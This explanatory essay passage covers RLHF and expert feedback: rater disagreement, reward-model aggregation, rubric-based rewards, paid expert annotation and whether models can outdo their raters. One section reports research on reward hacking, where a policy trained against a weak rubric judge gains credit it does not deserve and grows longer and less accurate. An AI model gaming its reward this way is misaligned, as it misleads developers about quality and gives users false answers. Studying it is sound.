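Kambhampati's objection was partly about waste and partly about safety. A system that learns its own representations from raw data may share few of them with the people who have to check it. One commercial system for detecting melanoma, for instance, was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. A dermatologist could have explained in a few words that the ink was irrelevant, but the system had no way to use the explanation.

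This is less of a problem now that users can give language models instructions in plain words, but RLHF still contains a version of the roundabout procedure that Kambhampati described. Developers write detailed instructions for raters, raters apply them to thousands of pairs of answers, and the reward model has to infer the instructions from the raters' choices. This is sensible for matters that need judgement, such as whether a joke is in good taste, but it is a slow and error-prone way to convey a rule that the developer has already written down, such as "give doses in milligrams".

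### Inferring experts' reasons from what they do

Language models may also be able to put experts' behaviour into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real conversations between tutors and children in the first five school grades, each ending with a mistake by the child. For every mistake, the data included a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

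Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their reasoning into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It typically produced about eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

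They then compared the two sets of steps in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes under different guidance and scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the inferred steps scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interviews, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. In the second, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote the replies, which GPT-4o scored only for usefulness and caring.

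| Guidance given to novices | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| Steps from expert interviews | 0.43 lower |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 lower |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from conversations | 0.09 higher |

The title claims more than these results support. The inferred steps did better than the interview steps mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. The inferred steps told tutors to open by acknowledging the child's effort and close with encouragement, whereas the interview steps mentioned encouragement only as one option among many. The interview steps were also a weak benchmark. They listed possible strategies without saying when to use each one, a gap that MYCIN's engineers would have kept asking questions to fill. GPT-4o did about as well with steps it had made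 up without seeing any conversations.

A language model, GPT-4o, also did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results held with newer models from other companies. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the inferred steps did worse than the interview steps.

Even so, the study suggests that experts' behaviour contains useful knowledge that an interview can miss. It is less useful for judging what choices alone can convey, because Cho and colleagues had full replies written by the experts. A rater who picks between two machine-written replies adds none of their own wording, so there is less evidence of what they know.

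### What the rater doesn't know

No method can extract knowledge that the rater lacks. GPQA, a test released in 2023, shows how quickly this becomes a problem at the edge of a field. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

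If people either know the answer or guess evenly among the four options, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Choosing between one right and one wrong answer, the outsiders would then pick the right one about 56% of the time and the specialists about 77%. This rough calculation is too simple, since people can often rule out an option without knowing the answer, but it suggests that a skilled outsider's choice on such questions would be little better than a coin toss.

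The specialists made the questions this hard on purpose, and most requests to a chatbot are much easier. But a developer who wants a model to do advanced chemistry can't solve the problem by giving intelligent generalists more time and a search engine.

### When experts disagree

Hiring specialists doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists each rate the same 360 AI models' replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm.

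The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The overall ICC was 0.27, so 73% of the variation came from disagreement between raters and from measurement error. For individual qualities, it ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the AI's limitations. Agreement on boundaries was worse than chance by Krippendorff's alpha, at −0.203 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

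Raters disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about most others. Their ratings of replies to suicidal messages differed from the average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and found that they had different ideas of a good reply. The first cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, and rated most replies highly if they avoided harm. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be wrong for another. The third also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the first was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.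 The first psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and the third gave 163 of those a 2.

The psychiatrists also lacked information that training could not supply. One said there was no objective test, like a blood test, for a good response. They couldn't know who the user was, or whether a reassuring reply would delay treatment for years.

These figures probably overstate the problem for standard RLHF. The form of ICC used here counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict rater and a lenient one may still prefer the same answer when they compare two. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, so comparing replies on that scale would mostly produce ties. Differences over what makes a good reply would still matter in comparisons, for instance between a warm reply and a more cautious one. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United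 States, and each rated every reply once, so nobody knows how consistently each would rate the same reply. The interviews are after-the-fact explanations of the kind Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, although the third psychiatrist's stated standard for boundaries fits the ratings closely.

### One score for several standards

A standard reward model receives the request and the answer but not the rater's identity. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. When they don't, the model still gives each answer a single score.

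Suppose 60% of psychiatrists always prefer a reply that says it comes from an AI, and 40% always prefer one that doesn't because they find the statement off-putting. The Bradley-Terry scores will differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, ideal training makes the first kind exp(0.4055/0.1), or about 58, times as likely as the second, so about 98% of the policy's replies will include the statement. The scores reflect the split correctly, but training on them almost eliminates the replies the minority prefers. With β at 1, the policy would keep the 60–40 split, but it would also change much less in response to every other preference.

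With three or more answers, a single score for each answer can lose the raters' preferences altogether. For example, three raters might compare a cautious reply, a warm reply and a culturally specific reply. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers warm, then specific, then cautious, and the third prefers specific, then cautious, then warm. Cautious beats warm, warm beats specific, and specific beats cautious, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model gives the three replies the same score even though every rater had a clear favourite.

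Some reward models include a reliability value for each rater. In the versions that Liu and colleagues describe, the model multiplies the difference between two responses' shared scores by this value. It predicts that a rater with a high value will nearly always choose the higher-scoring response, and that one with a value near zero will choose almost at random. This helps with careless raters but misrepresents those who disagree on principle. A psychiatrist who consistently disagrees with the majority would look like an unreliable judge of the majority's standard. Other models use information about the raters to predict different preferences for different people or groups, but the developer still has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

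Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping the ratings from each approach separate instead of merging them into one number. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general chatbot can't do this as easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be in crisis or only curious about ways to cope with stress.

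## Why are AI developers paying experts to write rules again?

Around the start of 2025, people in the AI industry began to worry that progress was levelling off. According to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York magazine, training on raters' grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code works. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such check. Developers therefore started paying professionals to write down what good work in their field must contain, much as MYCIN's engineers had asked two doctors to do fifty years earlier.

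Written criteria can convey much of what a choice between two answers leaves out. They show why an answer scores well and how much each point counts, and they can cover details that a hurried rater would miss. They also make better use of an expert's time, because once the expert has written a rubric, a language model can use it to judge thousands of answers.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a simple version of the method. Each prompt has its own rubric, typically of 7 to 20 criteria. The judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

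$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j* and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the judge's mark. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.8.

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, wants to know whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. An expert might write four criteria, which the judge then applies to two answers:

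| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions paracetamol as a possible alternative | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids claiming that a small dose is harmless | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 2.8 in total | 2.5/2.8 = 0.89 | 1.8/2.8 = 0.64 |

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

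Partial credit matters for this kind of training because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, consider a task that the policy gets right one time in ten. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and a reward of either 0 or 1 would then give them all the same score. A rubric can still rank the eight failures by how close they came to succeeding.

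### Do rubrics make models better?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts. They tested it on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. In their main baseline, the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
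| No further training | 0.082 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 0.249 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 0.316 |
| Rubric, fixed weights as in the formula | 0.298 |
| Rubric, judge reads it and gives one overall score | 0.319 |

The best rubric method scored about 7 points out of 100 higher than the baseline, a relative gain of 28%. It did only slightly better than showing the judge a good reference answer. That is not surprising, because OpenAI models, not experts, wrote the rubrics from those reference answers. On GPQA, the hard science test, the best rubric method scored 38.6% and the baseline 34.1%, but the rubric method's results varied by about 4 points from run to run.

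The weights mattered less than the formula suggests. The judge did better when it weighed the criteria itself, and in a further test, removing the weights left the score almost unchanged (0.376 without them, 0.372 with them). A generic rubric, the same for every prompt, scored only 0.290. Fixed weights had also been a weak point of the soybean pathologists' rules in the 1980s.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), who work for Surge AI, a company that sells this kind of data, tested expert-written rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts for tasks such as scheduling and business writing, with 10 to 40 criteria each. After training on about 900 of the prompts, a small model, Qwen3-4B, met 73.4% of the criteria on the held-out prompts, up from 57.9%. A model from the same family, roughly 60 times larger, met 73.9% without this training.

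The model also improved on two instruction-following tests designed by other teams. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The largest improvements were in long conversations, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive all at once or over several turns.

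These results compare one model before and after a single training run. They show that training on expert rubrics helps, but not that the experts were necessary. As evidence that they were, Mehta and colleagues cite a separate study in which the same judge reached the right verdict about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

### Getting criteria out of experts

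Writing a usable criterion takes some of the skill that knowledge engineers once needed to interview experts. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who says they want to improve their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Surge's experts therefore read several models' answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing criteria.

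They then test each criterion on the judge. The expert marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes and checks that the judge's mark changes too. One criterion required the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert had to specify that alliteration meant repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

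Bansal and colleagues, who work for the investment company Vanguard, came even closer to the MYCIN procedure. They wanted to train a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The explanations fell under four headings, which became weighted criteria. One was whether the rewrite kept the important names and dates. Before using the judge's scores in training, the team checked them against the experts' grades.

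They combined the rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. This improved search results by up to 6.7% over all-or-nothing rewards. Attempts in the same group received different scores in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under an all-or-nothing reward. But the test used a public set of general questions, so it provides little evidence of whether the rubric captured financial expertise.

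MYCIN's team took years to write about 500 rules, each of which could apply to any suitable patient. Surge's 1,000 training prompts have about 20,000 criteria, each of which applies to only one prompt. Feigenbaum had complained that expert knowledge risked breaking down into thousands of special cases. Developers now buy those special cases and train models to learn what they have in common.

### The trade in expert judgement

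This takes many experts. Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 of the workers, reports that AI companies are collectively paying billions of dollars for such criteria. Mercor, founded in 2023, reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025 and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. About 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. By August 2026 it was paying them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which is roughly $130 each per day. A competitor, Scale AI, claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available.

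The companies recruit lawyers, bankers and scientists, but also chefs, police sergeants and wildlife conservationists. One advertisement was for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Some workers write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics, apply them to answers, or write an ideal answer. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models still fail, so workers also have to invent such tasks. For larger projects, one team of professionals spends days creating the emails, slides and forecasts of an imaginary company, and a second team then writes tasks set inside it.

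Many of these people need the money because their usual work has become scarce, in some cases because of AI. Their work for the platforms is insecure too. Longreads published the account of a screenwriter whom four platforms hired and dropped on seven projects between February and April 2026. Workers told Dzieza that pay and time limits usually shrank as a project went on.

These conditions affect what the models learn. When one retail expert's time limit fell from eight hours a task to three and a half, she began using chatbots to write the tasks. Her employer forbids this because it is selling human expertise. Workers also rarely learn which company's model they are training or what happens to their criteria. Cohen and Axline, by contrast, saw at each meeting how MYCIN had applied the rules from the last one, and could correct them. Testing criteria on a judge, as Surge does, gives experts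 some of that feedback, but it shows them only how the judge applies a criterion, not how a model trained on it behaves.

### General principles

Developers also write rules that apply to every prompt. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a short list of principles in plain English. The model first answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model used a principle to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on these choices instead of raters' choices. This method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

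Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, see Constitutional AI as part of a wider shift from unstated standards of quality to explicit ones. Constitutional AI also moved most of the human contribution from the raters to the people who wrote the principles. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" contains very little information, and the model can apply it only because pretraining has already taught it a good deal about what people consider harmful.

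OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is a much longer set of general rules. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is founded on being faithful to what people intend. The other four values are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and caring about those affected. The revision removed much of the detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries and an updated order of priority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for "situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

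The change is smaller than it may sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases, whereas MYCIN's engineers had found that difficult patients were the ones worth discussing. Writing a value into the Spec also doesn't train a model to follow it. OpenAI's current models don't fully follow the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported from Reuters, and the company is still exploring ways to train them to do so.

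So developers are buying more detailed criteria for particular tasks, while at least one has made its general guidance less detailed. These fit together reasonably well, because someone writing a rubric knows the prompt and can be specific, whereas people writing a general code can't foresee every request and have to rely on the model to work out what the code implies.

### When a language model applies the rules

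Rubrics bring back the readable rules of expert systems. If a medical rubric gives too much credit for disclaimers, a doctor can find the rule responsible and change it.

But rubrics apply only during training. When a user asks about warfarin, the trained policy answers without consulting any rubric, so the user has no equivalent of typing WHY. The rubric shows what training rewarded but doesn't explain a particular answer.

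The other difference is that a language model has to interpret a rubric's criteria, such as "explains the risk of bleeding". MYCIN's conditions had fixed meanings, so the program only had to check, for example, whether it had recorded the organism as rod-shaped. Interpretation lets rubrics cover bedside manner and legal argument, which knowledge engineers could hardly have put into if-then rules, but it also means that the model can misapply a correct criterion.

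Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Whenever the training judge gave Qwen credit for a criterion it had previously failed, Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether all three panel models rejected the credit.

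During training with the weak judge, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept climbing long after the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. So a better judge removes most of this problem, though it costs much more to run.

The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. MYCIN could not make that mistake, because a rule supported its conclusion only if all its conditions were met. Other mistakes came from reading answers too generously, such as crediting a claim that was only implied or accepting an answer on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

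### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applied every criterion perfectly would still miss whatever the rubric didn't mention. Suppose answer A about ibuprofen also claimed, falsely, that warfarin causes knee pain. It would still score 0.89, because none of the four criteria covers that claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this on a large scale. Their panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against answers from the same model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

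The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should include, but much harder to list all the ways an answer could be misleading or padded. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

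This evidence is limited because the panel consisted of AI models, which may share blind spots, and each condition had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues also took their rubrics from a collection generated by AI models. Experts may be better at naming what to avoid, since about 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written criteria goes to correctness and unwanted content. That is still a minority, and the panel's verdicts on HealthBench prompts split in the same way. A higher HealthBench score, such as the one Gunjal and colleagues reported, therefore does not by itself show that the answers are better overall.

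Expert systems were brittle for a similar reason, because their authors couldn't think of every case. But a gap in MYCIN's rules affected only the patients whose cases it left out, and using the program didn't make the gap worse. Training against a rubric can turn an omission that would have mattered in a few cases into one that affects most of what the model writes. If longer answers earn more credit and nothing penalises false claims, each round of training favours longer answers, including those with false claims.

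The usual reply is that rubrics needn't stay fixed. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI compared answers from the policy being trained with answers from a reference model, and used the differences to write new criteria during training. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on fixed rubrics. If the policy starts to pad its answers, this method can add a criterion against padding before the habit becomes too strong.

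Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, went further and had the judge write new criteria for every pair of answers. The judge notes how the two answers differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores the pair on each one from −2 to 2. It follows a standing set of written guidelines on how to write criteria and which faults it must never excuse. People can edit the guidelines when they find a mistake, without retraining the judge. The system beat ordinary reward models on four tests of agreement with known preferences or correct answers, although that result does not compare revised rubrics with fixed ones.

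To improve the general guidelines, Jia and colleagues used a program that tried small edits and kept those that made the judge agree more often with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The written rules thus depend on the kind of data RLHF uses, much as MYCIN's rules had to pass tests on a library of old cases. Mahmoud and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether revising their rubrics during training would have kept the medical answers accurate. A revised rubric can catch a false claim only if the person or model revising it knows the claim is false.

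## What would it mean to exceed the raters, and can a model do work they could not do?

A rater can reward only what the rater recognises as good, so it may seem that a model trained on raters' choices can at best equal them. Whether that is true depends on what "exceeding the raters" means. Suppose a group of pharmacists rates a model's answers to questions about drug doses. Someone could then make three separate claims:

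- The policy does better work than the raters could. Its answers are more accurate and useful than the ones the pharmacists would write themselves.
- The reward model judges better than a single rater. Given two answers, it picks the correct one more often than a typical pharmacist does.
- The reward model is sometimes right where the group is wrong. It picks the correct answer in some cases where most of the pharmacists pick the other one.

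To test whether the policy does better work than the pharmacists, someone has to compare its answers with answers the pharmacists wrote, ideally with the same time and reference books and without telling the judges which is which. An answer key helps but isn't always necessary. If the pharmacists can tell good answers from bad ones and prefer the policy's answers to their own, that is reasonable evidence that the policy's work is better.

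The two claims about judgement do need ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the raters. Suppose 100 pairs of answers each contain one correct answer, and the majority of the pharmacists picks it in 80 pairs. A reward model picks correctly in 75 of those 80 and in 5 of the other 20, so it disagrees with the majority ten times and is right in five of them. Without the correct answers, a developer can't tell the model's five corrections from its five mistakes. A developer who treats the majority vote as the truth will count all ten as mistakes, and by that standard no reward model can do better than to copy the majority. The same problem arises when the model disagrees with a single pharmacist, since only the correct answer shows which of them was wrong.

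In this example, the reward model and the group both get 80 right, so the model is no more accurate overall. A model can therefore be right in some cases where the group is wrong without being a better judge, and this is of little use unless someone can identify those cases.

Published studies often measure agreement with raters instead of accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that its larger reward model agreed with raters' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as a second rater did. This doesn't show that either picked the better summary, and it isn't obvious that "better" means anything here beyond what people prefer.

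### What the raters are there to do

Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that developers rarely make clear what raters' judgements are for, and sets out three possibilities: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. Coyne finds this in InstructGPT, whose designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The designers can overrule any rater they disagree with. A model can exceed the raters here by matching the designers more closely than the raters do, but it can't exceed the designers, because their opinion is the standard. That standard can be imprecise, because designers may disagree with each other. On one set of comparisons in the summarisation study, raters agreed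 with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

When raters serve as evidence, they help the designers find something out, such as whether a dose is safe. Talk of exceeding raters makes most sense here, because the dose is safe or unsafe whatever anyone thinks, so a model could be right even if every rater were mistaken. Raters can also give evidence about a community's opinions, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. A model might predict those opinions better than any one rater or an unrepresentative group of raters. But it couldn't be right about them while the whole community was wrong, because the correct answer is whatever the community thinks.

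When raters have authority, their choices count because of who they are, not because they are likely to be correct. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, chosen at random to represent the public. One of his examples is whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy or decline to answer. If a representative panel votes that it should decline, a model that answers anyway has failed to follow the panel's decision rather than exceeded the panel.

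This doubt applies to judging work but not to doing it, since legislators can choose a bridge design that none of them could have drawn. Coyne, following the philosopher David Estlund, also accepts mixed cases such as juries, whose verdicts bind people partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are chosen at random. A model might judge the facts more accurately than a jury, but that would not give it the right to return the verdict.

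A single answer can raise questions of all these kinds. A reply about medication, for example, contains a dose, has a tone, and may touch on a public controversy. Coyne recommends collecting judgements on each quality separately, with different raters and instructions. Considering one quality at a time also makes it easier to tell whether a model has exceeded its raters.

### Why recognising good work can be easier than producing it

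A person or model doing a piece of work has to find one good result among an enormous number of possible ones, but judging the work only requires looking at the result. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. Someone walking the maze has to know which way to turn at every point, while someone judging the attempt only has to check that the path reaches the goal without passing through a wall.

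Anyone who can recognise a good answer can in principle produce one, by making random attempts and keeping the good ones. This is usually far too slow for a person but not for a computer. Suppose each of a policy's attempts has a 1% chance of being better than its raters could write. A batch of 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the reward model has learned from the raters to score such answers highly, reinforcement learning makes them more likely, so the next batch is better on average.

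Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, work out how much a judge can add. A policy writes two drafts and the judge picks one. The average gain in quality over a single draft is

$$\text{gain} = \mu \times \nu$$

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If drafts typically differ by 20 points out of 100 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, even though the judge is wrong 30% of the time. The gain is zero if the drafts are equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse one.

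Swamy and colleagues looked for this difference between producing and judging in an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They began by asking why developers usually get better results by first training a reward model on the raters' choices, then having it score new answers from the policy, than by training the policy directly on those choices. This is puzzling because building a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, and the new answers add none.

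Both routes used the same starting model, the same choices and the same training algorithm. On the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from direct training. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained directly on the choices, without new human data.

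Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found least evidence against the idea that judging summaries well is simpler to learn than writing them well. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. The tests used small models and a single task, so the explanation may not hold everywhere. But it fits the view that raters supply a standard and the computer searches for outputs that meet it.

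### The backflip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, an early case of a model doing what its raters could not. The researchers made the 900 comparisons for this task themselves, but they could not control the robot's joints as the model did. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement consistently.

However, a hand-written reward formula could also specify a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) trained a robot with one taken from Christiano and colleagues' own work. Their experiment therefore shows that people's choices were enough to produce the skill, but not that they were necessary.

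In Enduro, one of the Atari games, an agent trained on people's choices did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score. A beginner in this racing game rarely overtakes another car by accident, so the score alone gives an agent little to learn from. The raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. People who can recognise partial progress can guide a search that would otherwise take much longer.

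### Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to imitate the one- or two-sentence summaries that people often put at the end of long Reddit posts. They then trained some of these models further on raters' choices. Finally, they had raters compare each model's summaries with the posters' own.

| Model | How often raters preferred it to the poster's summary |
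|---|---|
| About 13 billion parameters, imitation only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, trained on choices | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, trained on choices, adjusted for length | about 65% |

The length adjustment was necessary because the models trained on choices wrote longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. The adjustment lowered these models' results by about five percentage points. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and they gave a 7 to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters'.

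The posters were not the raters, though, and they weren't trying to meet OpenAI's criteria. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about his first date, and his own summary doesn't mention that he has never been on one, but the model's does. A rater who had read the post carefully and had time to write a summary might well have included it too.

Human-written summaries can be easy to beat, even when they come from news sites. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters scored the first three sentences of a news article higher than the summary supplied with it, at 6.23 to 5.54 on the seven-point scale, although much of the difference was due to length. The researchers checked 20 cases where the preference was especially strong. In 13 of them the supplied summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

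Testing whether the model does better work than its raters would require comparing its summaries with summaries the raters wrote. Stiennon and colleagues did not collect enough of those to train a rival model, because it would have cost too much. Their study therefore shows that raters' choices can make a model write better than the people it first imitated, but not that the model wrote better than the raters themselves.

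Another objection is that raters' preference for a piece of work doesn't make it better. They may prefer an answer because it is long or persuasively wrong. The objection has limited force here, because the raters could check each summary against the whole post and the researchers regularly compared the raters' choices with their own. The reward model was less reliable than the raters. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained hard against such a reward model will learn to write longer summaries than the raters wanted.

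### How much of the credit belongs to pretraining?

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, argues more broadly that a model trained on people's written answers can't write better than the best of those people, and picks up bad habits from the worst. With RLHF, the model can try ways of writing that none of them would have thought of, and annotators can still judge the results, just as people who can't paint can criticise a painting. The report "posits" that RLHF is what fundamentally enables language models to write better than human annotators.

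The evidence for that last step is thin. One chart shows Llama 2's worst answers gradually disappearing over successive rounds of training. This would raise the average without necessarily producing anything better than the best annotator's work. The report also cites two papers by other researchers in which models surpassed annotators on certain tasks. Neither the chart nor the report's discussion of those papers separates the effect of RLHF from that of pretraining.

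Pretraining, rather than RLHF, may explain how a model can do work its raters could not, because it exposes the model to far better writers than most annotation teams employ. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the point that annotators can judge work better than they could write themselves, but adds that RLHF needs a strong starting model to work efficiently.

In the summarisation study, a small model trained on raters' choices did better than a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate, which is some evidence that pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the larger model had learned to imitate Reddit posters, so part of its disadvantage may have come from poor examples. A fairer test would train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on examples written by skilled raters and the other on their choices between answers, with the same amount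 of rater time spent on each.

The backflip was learned without pretraining, but for writing, pretraining probably supplies most of the ability, and the raters' choices determine how reliably the model uses it. This matters more for how much credit RLHF should get than for whether the finished model can write better than its raters.

### A model that judges its own stories

If most of the ability comes from pretraining, a model might be able to improve without raters. Motwani and colleagues tried this with short stories. They first checked whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could pick out better stories than it usually wrote. It wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, rated the winners better than single drafts more than half the time, even when Qwen chose from only two drafts. The advantage grew with the number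 of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

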